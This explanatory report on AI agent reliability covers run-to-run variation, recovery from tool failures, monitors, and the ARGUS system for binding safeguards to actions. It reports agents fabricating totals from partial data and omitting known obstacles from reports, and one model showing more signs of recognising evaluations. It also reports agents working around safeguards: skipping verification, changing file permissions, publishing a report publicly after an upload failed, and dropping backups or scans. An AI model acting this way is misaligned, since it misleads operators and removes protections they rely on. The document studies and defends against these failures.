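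An agent's total score can stay nearly the same between runs even when the tasks it solves change. *ReFold* (2026), which presents a way of shortening an agent's history, ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature 0. One configuration solved 37 tasks in the first run and 39 in the second, failing three of the original 37 and solving five others. In six of the seven configurations, the total changed by no more than three, while between two and seven tasks changed in each direction. The total may be enough for comparing two models, but a company that depends on one particular task needs to know whether the result for that task changes between runs.

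### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures separate these concerns. The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the probability that all $k$ succeed is called pass^k. To estimate them, researchers run each task $m$ times and count the successes, $s_i$ for task $i$, and the failures, $f_i$. They then work out what would happen if they drew $k$ of the $m$ attempts at random. The draw contains at least one success with probability $q_i$ and nothing but successes with probability $r_i$:

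$$q_i = 1 - \binom{f_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k} \qquad r_i = \binom{s_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

The average of $q_i$ over all tasks is pass@k, and the average of $r_i$ is pass^k. Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $m$. If an agent solves a task in three of ten runs, five of those runs chosen at random will include at least one success 92% of the time, but they can never all be successes because there are only three.

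DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym succeeded in 34.4% of single attempts. It is tempting to calculate the probability of five successes in a row as $0.344^5$, which is about 0.5%. The measured figure was 15.5%, some thirty times higher. The calculation would be right only if every task had the same 34.4% chance. The table compares the measured results with two imaginary agents that have the same average:

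| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 34.4% chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Always solves the same 34.4% of tasks | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

The real agent falls between these two cases. In a typical set of five attempts per task, it solved 15.5% of tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. The 34.4% success rate is an average over all tasks and may be far from the agent's chance of solving any particular one.

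Whether an agent's errors are predictable affects what a company can do about them. Suppose two invoice agents both get 95% of entries right. One always misreads invoices from the same few suppliers, so the company can find those suppliers and handle their invoices separately. The other has a 5% chance of misreading any invoice, so the company can't safely leave any supplier's invoices unchecked.

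### Whether newer models are more consistent

The three models in Bjarnason and colleagues' study were well behind the best of 2026. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers ran each model five times on two benchmarks, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. The benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and a set of 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service.

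To measure how consistent an agent's results were, they gave each task the score

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved it, and averaged the scores over all tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1. With five runs, a single exception lowers the score to 0.36, and a three-to-two split lowers it to 0.04. Other measures compared how often each type of action occurred, the order of the actions, and the time and money the run used.

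All 15 models gave inconsistent results. Agents tended to take similar actions from run to run but in a different order. For example, a coding agent might always read files, edit them and run tests, but sometimes write the tests before the edit and sometimes after. The finished code may be equally good, but a reviewer can't rely on one description of how the agent works.

Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily, but the study's overall reliability score, which combines consistency with other properties, improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. The study used two benchmarks and one agent program for each, so it can't establish that this holds for agents in general. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral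 Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work on another benchmark in which more accurate models also tended to be more consistent.

The improvement on OSWorld may be larger. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests, an agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. Aggarwal and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks, at its low reasoning setting. Its average score, which includes credit for partly completed tasks, was 90.8%, give or take 1.8 points. An average that high leaves less room for tasks that succeed only some of the time, but it doesn't measure how many tasks the agent completed in all five runs.

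Current models still vary on harder work. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, asked whether a recorded benchmark score would hold if someone ran the agent again. They used public results from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in which agents work through a computer's command line, with five runs per task. They treated the earliest run as the recorded one and counted how often the results disagreed:

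| Model | Tasks with mixed results, of 66 | Passes in the recorded run | Of those, passes on tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 47 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 34 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 19 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 37 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 28 | 43 | 21 |

Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same agent failed in at least one other run. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 passed such a task in about 2.7 of five runs.

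Looking only at passes selects the runs that went well, so repeats can only match them or do worse. Failures can also become passes when repeated, so the benchmark's overall scores are not necessarily too high. On a second benchmark of long professional tasks, Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancelled out, so the average was about right even though many individual results were not.

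On Agents' Last Exam, results changed between pass, partial success and fail on between 18% and 46% of tasks. Newer versions were not always more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam, where its results changed on 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 11 for Opus 5.

If newer models are steadier on OSWorld than on these harder benchmarks, one explanation is that easy tasks can be completed in many ways, while tasks near the limit of an agent's ability may allow only a few. If so, each generation of models becomes dependable on tasks that used to be difficult but remains erratic on the hardest tasks people give it. The evidence is incomplete. Rabanser and colleagues compared GAIA's three difficulty levels and found that some models became less consistent on harder questions and others became more consistent.

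Five runs also give only a rough estimate of how much an agent varies. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Agents' Last Exam in two campaigns with the same configuration. Results changed on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one campaign and on 46.0% of a 50-task subset in the other. Detecting rare failures takes many more runs.

### Repeatable but hard to predict

An agent that does the same thing every time it gets the same input can still behave unexpectedly when the input changes slightly. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword every task five ways without changing its meaning, then compared each agent's accuracy on the rewordings and the originals. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline tools in τ-bench leave few valid ways to complete a request, so a slight misreading does limited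 damage. On the open web, which agents search in GAIA, a different reading of the question can lead to a different search, and the rest of the run depends on what that search returns.

Suppose the invoice agent's instruction is "Enter the amount we owe each supplier", and it enters the gross sum in all 100 runs. A colleague tidies the wording to "Enter each supplier's invoice amount", and the agent now enters the net sum in all 100. Repeated tests of either instruction would show no variation, but the engineers could not have predicted that the edit would change the ledger.

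*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* found that an agent can behave consistently when it repeats one task and still lack a coherent strategy across several. Watching an agent import one supplier's invoices a hundred times may therefore reveal little about how it will handle another supplier's.

An agent could make up for this by warning people when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. In newer models, the average rating was closer to the actual success rate. On GAIA, however, newer models were not noticeably better at rating their successes above their failures, and some of the most recent were worse, so a company may know that about one answer in ten is wrong but not know which ones.

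### When variation helps

Retrying a failed task can help only if the agent's runs differ, because a later attempt may then succeed by taking a different route. Five attempts raised the share of tasks that DeepSWE-preview solved at least once from 34.4% to 52.9%. In SaaS-Bench, taking the best of three attempts raised the scores of four models by about eight points.

Suppressing variation can also make single attempts worse, and it doesn't always make a model more reliable. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. In tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, deterministic settings made two of the small models more reliable and the Qwen model less so.

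Training may be a better way to reduce variation. Abichandani and colleagues compared two runs that started from the same history. Each pair of actions scored 0 if the actions were equivalent, 1 if they contradicted each other and 0.5 if the relation was unclear, and later steps counted for less. They trained a small network to predict the total and used its predictions to reward Qwen models for consistent behaviour. Progress on tasks varied less between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and final progress improved in all eight.

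Retries help only if someone knows which attempt succeeded. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry up to five times after failing the benchmark's own checks. Kimi K2.5's success rate rose from 50.8% to 62.3% when it was told only that it had failed, and to 72.7% when it also received feedback on what was wrong. The invoice import has no such check, and a second attempt may add new entries to the ledger without removing the old ones.

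Clearer instructions reduce the need for retries. When the researchers rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the checks required, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They could do this because they had the scoring code and knew what each task was supposed to produce. In the invoice example, nobody knew the instructions needed clarifying until the supplier changed its format.

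## What agents do when a tool fails

The variation that makes an agent hard to test can also help it work around a fault that nobody planned for. GitHub Next makes the strongest case for this view, calling agents "counter-nondeterministic". Its researchers grant that nobody knows in advance which steps an agent will take, but they argue that the result is predictable because the agent chooses each action based on its goal and what it has just observed. Services go down and files move, and a component that can change its steps copes with this better than one that can't.

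Their example is a person who has forgotten the date of their college graduation. An agent with access to the person's old emails, calendar and photographs might find the date in any of them. Different runs would search in different places, but there is only one right answer.

### Three strategies, applied to the invoice import

GitHub Next describes three ways in which agents get round a fault, and each could rescue the invoice import on some night.

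An agent can resubmit a rejected request in a new form. For example, if the tool's supplier renames a setting from "since" to "from_date", the agent can find the new name in the error message and use it.

An agent can also look for a resource that has moved. If a supplier moves its invoices to a new web address, the old address returns a "not found" error. The agent can search the supplier's documentation, find the new address and carry on.

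An agent can also use the data in a response that reports an error. The supplier's server might report an error because it failed to produce PDF copies of the invoices, but still include all forty sums in the same response. The import needs only the sums, so the agent can take them and ignore the error.

GitHub Next concludes that engineers should build systems that return a reason when they reject a request, give resources names that remain recognisable after a move, and report what succeeded even when the operation as a whole failed.

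Each strategy can also fail without anyone noticing. The new address might hold test invoices, and the response with the error might contain thirty sums instead of forty. The graduation example avoids this problem because the agent can check the emails and photographs against each other. In the invoice job, the gross and net sums both look like what the ledger needs, and no error message helps the agent choose. An agent can reliably reach its goal only if it can distinguish the right result from similar ones.

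Whether agents recover from a tool failure is an empirical question. The agent has to notice that something is wrong, choose another course, reach the goal, and report what happened. A run can fail at any of these stages, and the remedy depends on which.

### Noticing

Researchers study these stages through fault injection, deliberately causing specific failures to see how a system responds. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a travel-booking service and a stock-trading interface. Each trial had either no fault or one of four: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in the right format. The wrong value might be a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

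A judge model read what the agent wrote next and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched a human coder's on 86% of the 92 trials both coded.

Agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. The rates for the three explicit faults were within one percentage point of one another, even though a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. This suggests that the agents reacted more to the error message than to the type of fault. The 58.8% figure overstates how often agents noticed the wrong value, because the judge also recorded a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call had succeeded.

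Some of the wrong values were recognizable as errors, such as a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity. Others may have been impossible to detect. Even a careful agent can't tell that a price is 20% too high if nothing else in the prompt mentions the price.

Kraishan used small or older models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and Qwen3. Larger ones have the same weakness. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a benchmark called ToolMaze. It has 400 tasks, and in each one a chosen tool either returns an error or returns a well-formed but wrong value, such as a negative number of items in stock. The fault may be transient, so that a second call works, or permanent. An agent recovers if it retries a transient fault, finds another route round a permanent one, or gives up when no route exists.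 With a prompt that warned of possible tool failures, the average recovery rates were:

| Fault | Explicit error | Wrong value, no error |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

Agents recovered less often from a transient wrong value than from a permanent fault that came with an error message. The wrong value should have been easier to fix, since the agent only had to call the tool again, while the permanent fault required a new plan or a decision to stop.

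### Why partial data leads to invented answers

An agent that misses a fault goes on to build on the bad result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often this ends in a wrong answer. Their agents worked with real files, real databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, under nine kinds of fault. The researchers graded each final answer as correct, as fabricated (it asserts a wrong or unsupported value), or as an honest failure (it reports that the data is unavailable, or gives no result). The outcomes of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 525 for each model, were:

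| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Two of the four models, both Llamas, are well behind the current state of the art and lower the average success rate. But a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how often it fabricated answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but more than three times as many fabricated ones.

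The type of fault made a larger difference:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 27.8% | 13.9% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Program exits with an error | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
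| Resource not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

These figures probably understate the danger of partial data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs in which it fired. In some of those runs, the tool had returned only one row, so there was nothing to cut.

"Fabricated" is a harsh word for some of these answers. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. It made nothing up, but presenting a partial sum as the total misleads anyone who relies on it, just as an invented figure would.

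Kaynar and colleagues found that when a persistent fault produced a visible error, agents that barely retried the call were more likely to fabricate an answer than those that retried it several times. Agents that repeated the same call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that repeated it three or more times. Those that retried more failed honestly in 82.2% of runs. In 91% of runs where a fault produced partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once. The researchers call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds its answer on it.

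The comparison of retries is weak evidence on its own, because refused access both prompts more retries and gives the agent less to build on. A second experiment therefore held the tool and the moment of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, in 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when they received a refusal. Partial data contains real figures in the expected format, so an agent can reach a wrong answer through ordinary arithmetic, whereas after a refusal it would have to make up a figure. The pattern was clearest in DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) and faint in the smallest Llama model (37% against 33%).

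If the supplier's server sends only twenty of forty invoices but reports success, an agent that behaves like those in the experiment may well enter the twenty and finish. If the server instead requires a new password, the agent is more likely to report that it could not get in, so an engineer will know by morning.

### Instructions, reasoning and a monitor

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful, but the results are mixed. Kraishan added a line asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. Across the versions with and without extended reasoning, the model noticed 60.6% of wrong values before the line was added and 59.6% after. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never to invent a value. An agent can follow that instruction only if it notices that data is missing. Fabrication after a permission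 error fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%.

Zhu and colleagues had much more success with a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined how to handle them. When a tool returned one wrong value, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.75% of tasks without the warning and 27.75% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 6.75% to 43.25%. Their models were more capable than Kraishan's and their prompt was more specific, so either could explain the difference. Gemini completed about 70% of the same tasks when nothing failed, so the warning made up only part of the loss.

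Evidence on reasoning also appears to conflict. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they answer, with ordinary models from the same families, and found that the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. But Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning altogether, while Kraishan tested whether a longer deliberation phase adds anything. Kraishan's measure also counts a fault as missed if the agent spotted it but didn't mention it. Three pairs of older models can't settle the question, but the results don't support the choice of a reasoning model just because it seems more cautious.

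Kaynar and colleagues also tried a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that follows the run. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each step and may send the agent a correction, for example to stop repeating a call that can't succeed. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor checks it in stages, mostly with ordinary code:

1. It extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool's output.
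2. If the answer contains no checkable value, it asks the agent to restate the result.
3. If the task calls for a total, an average or a count, it recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved.
4. For the remaining cases, it asks the model whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

The calculation in stage 3 runs before any objection under stage 1, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output. An objection sends the answer back for one revision but does not block it, so a mistaken objection does little harm. The researchers chose code because an earlier monitor, which used the model to judge whether an answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones in 118 objections.

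With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Both Llama models gained about twenty points of accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 5.7 points, though its rate of fabricated answers also fell, by 6.9 points. Some of the benefit may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks. That advice also accounts for most of the overhead, which averages 6.4 extra model calls in a run of about eleven steps.

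The monitor helped least with partial data, the most dangerous fault, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs the monitor never acted, because it responds only to errors and none appeared. The checks on the final answer don't help much either, because if the agent receives only half the rows, their sum still matches the data it received. The invoice import has the same problem, since the supplier's response contains both the gross and the net sum, and a check that the ledger entry matches a tool's output would approve either.

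### Choosing another course

An agent that notices an error must still choose how to respond. It should retry the same request after a "service unavailable" message, correct the request after a message that a field must not be empty, and stop and tell the user if it is refused for lack of permission. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether models choose correctly among these responses and found that this depends heavily on where the error appears in the conversation.

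Most agents receive a tool's error message among the tool results. When the error appeared there, five of six open-weight models retried the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never retried. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error as a note next to the user's request, the same five models chose correctly almost every time for temporary and correctable errors, even without advice on what to do.

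This arrangement had a serious side effect on Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped after 95% of errors that it could not fix, but it stopped after only 2% when the failed call was removed and the note was added to the earlier request, even though the note said that retrying would not help. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tried the blunt instruction "Do not call any tool again", and it stopped in none of 60 cases. The fix for both models was to leave the failed call in the record and put the note in a new user message after it. Llama-3.3-70B then stopped every time.

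Woo and colleagues held the model, the error and the advice constant and made the model's output fully repeatable, so the placement of the text must have caused the difference. They tested 13 models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, all far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the size of the effect varied widely. But the result matters for predictability in general, because an engineer who reads the error message and the instructions may still be unable to say what the agent will do. The agent's behavior also depends on how the surrounding program assembles the prompt, and a routine update may change that program.

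The researchers built the better arrangement into a server that detects errors and inserts the notes automatically. It raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones, although its rules gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's 24 tasks. A program that had the exact fault and passed it to the model raised success on ToolMaze by another 17 to 19 points. This suggests that tools which state clearly what went wrong, much as GitHub Next recommends, would help more than careful placement of the notes.

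A request that times out may still have succeeded, so an agent that follows advice to retry may record the same invoice twice. These experiments did not measure that risk.

When repeating or correcting the call is no use, the agent needs a different plan. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, agents coped best when the broken tool had a direct substitute. They did worse when there was no alternative or when they had to search through many interlocking ones. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of only about 5 points in recovery, compared with about 18 points in task completion when there were no faults. The trend is rough because it comes from just six models from different companies, but it gives no reason to expect recovery to improve as fast as ordinary performance.

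Agents rarely get stuck in exact loops. Depending on the fault, between 12.5% and 22.2% of Kraishan's trials contained at least three consecutive calls to the same tool, but those calls were identical in under 2%. The reasoning models changed their approach more often, by 10.4 percentage points, but did not recover more often.

### Reaching the goal

GitHub Next's central claim is that runs converge on the goal by different paths. Kraishan's fault-free trials test this directly by comparing the environment at the end of two runs of the same model on the same task. The runs count as reaching the same state only if every recorded field has the same value after both. This happened 63.3% of the time. The rate was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning and 41.7% for three of the other models.

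The test is strict, because a single different field counts as disagreement even if either value would satisfy the user. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the destination is predictable, at least for these models. It also changes how one should read the results with faults. A run counts as recovered if it ends in the same state as a fault-free run, so the natural ceiling is 63.3% and not 100%:

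| Condition | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate. For the other faults, the drop was within ordinary variation, which supports GitHub Next's view that agents absorb many failures. The figure for wrong values may miss some errors, because Kraishan altered only what the tool returned and left the environment intact. An agent that received a wrong bank balance and passed it on to the user would still end in the right state. The invoice agent copies what it reads into the ledger, where a wrong value would do lasting damage.

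Agents recovered about as often when they had noticed a problem (55.6% of trials) as when they hadn't (55.7%). These totals combine different types of fault, and wrong values were both the hardest to notice and among the easiest to recover from. Within a single type of fault, agents that noticed the problem were somewhat more likely to recover, but part of that advantage disappeared once Kraishan accounted for differences between models.

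The best evidence for improvisation comes from a study that broke the original solution on purpose. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took tasks that agents perform through a computer's command line and looked for assumptions on which a successful run had relied, such as that a certain folder was writable. They then changed the computer so that the assumption was false, and told the agent nothing. They kept a changed task only if the original reference solution now failed and an adapted one worked. A fixed script of that solution would therefore score zero on every changed task. The table gives the success rates of three agents on single attempts:

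| Model | Endless Terminals, original and changed | TB-Lite, original and changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original and changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |

GPT-5.5 completed more than 70% of tasks on which the reference solution did not work. Its scores may be slightly high, because the researchers also used GPT-5.5 to create the changes and kept only those it could overcome at least once. The changes still lowered scores considerably, and the size of the drop did not closely match a model's ability. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on the original tasks, but the changes lowered its score by ten points more than they lowered GPT-5.5's.

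Telling the agent about the change, without saying how to deal with it, restored much of the lost performance. Agents had often seen evidence of the change on their own, but the weaker ones failed to work out the cause, repeated what had already failed, and gave up early. Recovery therefore seems to include diagnosing the problem after noticing it and before replanning, and a useful error message can supply that diagnosis.

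An agent can recover from some faults only by doing something its operator might not want. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the permissions of files they were not allowed to read. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after permission errors rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. That is excellent recovery by the study's measure, but in a real company a file may have been locked for a reason, and changing its permissions can remove a safeguard.

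### Reporting what happened

A person can correct a poor recovery only if they learn that it took place. Woo and colleagues asked a coding agent to fetch data and write it to a file, but had the data service refuse access, so any file of results had to be invented. With the error in its usual place, the agent reported the refusal in 67% of runs and wrote an invented file in 33% when using Qwen3-8B, and did each in 50% of runs with the larger Qwen3-32B. With the error restated in a new message, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The test had only six tasks for each model, and both models are small, but changing how the error reached the model was enough to produce an honest report.

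None of these fault-injection studies tested agents built on the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may notice more tool failures and recover from them more often, but they do not necessarily report them better. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests both models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

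The company's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), refers to "known obstacles". These agents had noticed the problem but didn't report it. That may be why instructions worked here but did so little for partial data, because an agent can be told to disclose what it has already found. Mowshowitz is wary of such test results in general, since GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested.

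An instruction to report every obstacle would help with the invoice import on the night the supplier demands a new password, but it might not help on the night the "amount" field disappears. If the model treats "gross_amount" as the obvious replacement, it has no obstacle to report, and its report will contain only the number of invoices it entered. The engineer would have to ask for something more specific, such as a list of every field whose name differs from the night before, and she would need to have thought of the fault in advance to ask for that.

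## How a successful recovery can cause harm

An agent can work around a fault, finish the job and report honestly what it did, and still cause harm, because the steps it skipped may have protected something.

Suppose the old invoice import looks up every invoice number in the ledger before it writes an entry, so that the company doesn't pay the same invoice twice. One night the lookup times out. In the old program, the timeout raises an exception and the line that writes the entry never runs. The agent has a separate tool for writing to the ledger, which works even without a lookup. If the agent writes the forty entries directly, the amounts may all be right, but the company may pay twice for an invoice that the supplier sent again by mistake.

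The instruction "enter tonight's invoices" doesn't mention duplicates because, in fixed code, the order of the lines enforces the rule against them. When an agent chooses its own route, the rule holds only if the new route happens to enforce it.

### A report that nobody scanned

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, give the example of an agent that has to upload a report to an external service. The agent should first scan the report for sensitive information and check that it is authorised to send it. If the scanning service is down, the agent can look for another scanner or upload the report without scanning it. The report arrives either way, but in the second case nobody knows whether it contained anything confidential.

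An agent can recover safely by taking different steps from the ones originally planned. If it must back up a file before editing it and the backup service fails, it can make an ordinary copy instead, as long as it does so before the edit. If it edits first and copies afterwards, it has performed the same two operations and a backup file exists, but the original text is gone. Neither a list of the tools used nor the edited file would reveal the loss.

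Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company very like the upload example. An upload to an internal drive failed, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before they take effect, blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a similar case from an internal incident log. A deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips verification.

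### How often agents drop a protective step

Ma and colleagues gave seven models twelve tasks involving file edits, uploads and database queries. Each task had an explicit protective requirement, such as keeping a copy of the original file. In one set of runs nothing failed, in another the researchers injected a random fault, and in the third they made the protective step itself fail. They judged the outcome from the files, the uploads received and the queries executed, so an agent's own report could not affect the result. Of 756 runs, 747 ended normally:

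| Condition | Ran without the required protection | Lost protection after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 33.5% | – |
| Random fault | 37.2% | 3.6% (9 of 247) |
| Fault in the protective step | 49.4% | 16.5% (41 of 249) |

In 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, the agent still completed the task. Anyone who checked only the result would have counted these as successful recoveries. One kind of fault accounted for 41 of the 50 runs and the other for 9, partly because agents did not encounter the two kinds equally often.

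A third of the runs without any fault also lacked the required protection, so recovery was not the only problem. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing protective step, it had worked without one from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with such a fault. The seven models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and they differ so much that the averages don't reliably predict how any particular agent will behave.

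Clearer error messages did not help. In a second experiment, four of the models received only a status message when the protective step failed. They dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the message reported an explicit failure, in 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and in 48 of 142 when it gave the status as unknown. Some runs also included a tool to check whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, the agent went ahead after this tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

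Every loss of protection in this experiment came after the model had been told about the failure and had continued with a new response. The cause therefore differs from that of the quiet failures in Kraishan's trials, where agents often gave no sign of noticing a wrong value. Repeated failures made the loss more likely with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail only once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

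### Attaching the condition to the effect

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, a system called ARGUS, attaches each protective condition to the effect it protects against. The rule is no longer "scan, then upload" but "no file leaves unless a valid scan covers it", and it applies whichever tool the agent uses. Engineers write these rules in advance, outside the agent's control. When the agent proposes an action, the system works out which conditions are still unmet:

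$$U_t = \{\, o \in O(P, a_t, s_t) \mid \neg\,\mathrm{Valid}(o, E_t, s_t) \,\}$$

Here $P$ is the set of rules, $a_t$ the proposed action and $s_t$ the current state of the files and permissions. $O$ gives the conditions that apply to this action, and $E_t$ is the evidence collected so far. The action goes ahead only if $U_t$ is empty.

Most of the work is deciding what counts as evidence. A call to the scanner counts only if the scan succeeds, and only for one destination and one version of the file. The system identifies the version by a short code computed from the file's contents, so if the agent edits the report after the scan, the code changes and the scan no longer counts. If the scanner fails after the agent has obtained authorisation, the authorisation remains valid and only the scan is outstanding. For file edits, the system looks for an exact copy of the original, made by any tool.

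An agent can also submit a whole recovery plan in advance. The system tries the plan on copies of the files and rejects it if any step would break a rule. It then checks the conditions again before each real action, because a permission may have expired or a file may have changed in the meantime.

An experiment tested this with four models in 864 runs. A third of the runs had no protection system, a third had one that only refused forbidden actions, and a third had one that also explained what was missing and how to obtain it. All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without a system, and none in the 576 runs scheduled with one. A system that blocks every forbidden action will always prevent these losses if it works correctly, so the number of tasks the agents could still finish is a more useful measure.

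When the protective service failed and nothing stopped the agents, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks, but only 7 of those with the protection in place. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36, 19 of them with protection. Some agents got stuck when the system refused without explaining what was missing. GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks without explanations and 21 of 33 with them. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every task even without explanations. Agents could also submit a plan, but they rarely did, and the system accepted only 23. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from telling the agents what was missing.

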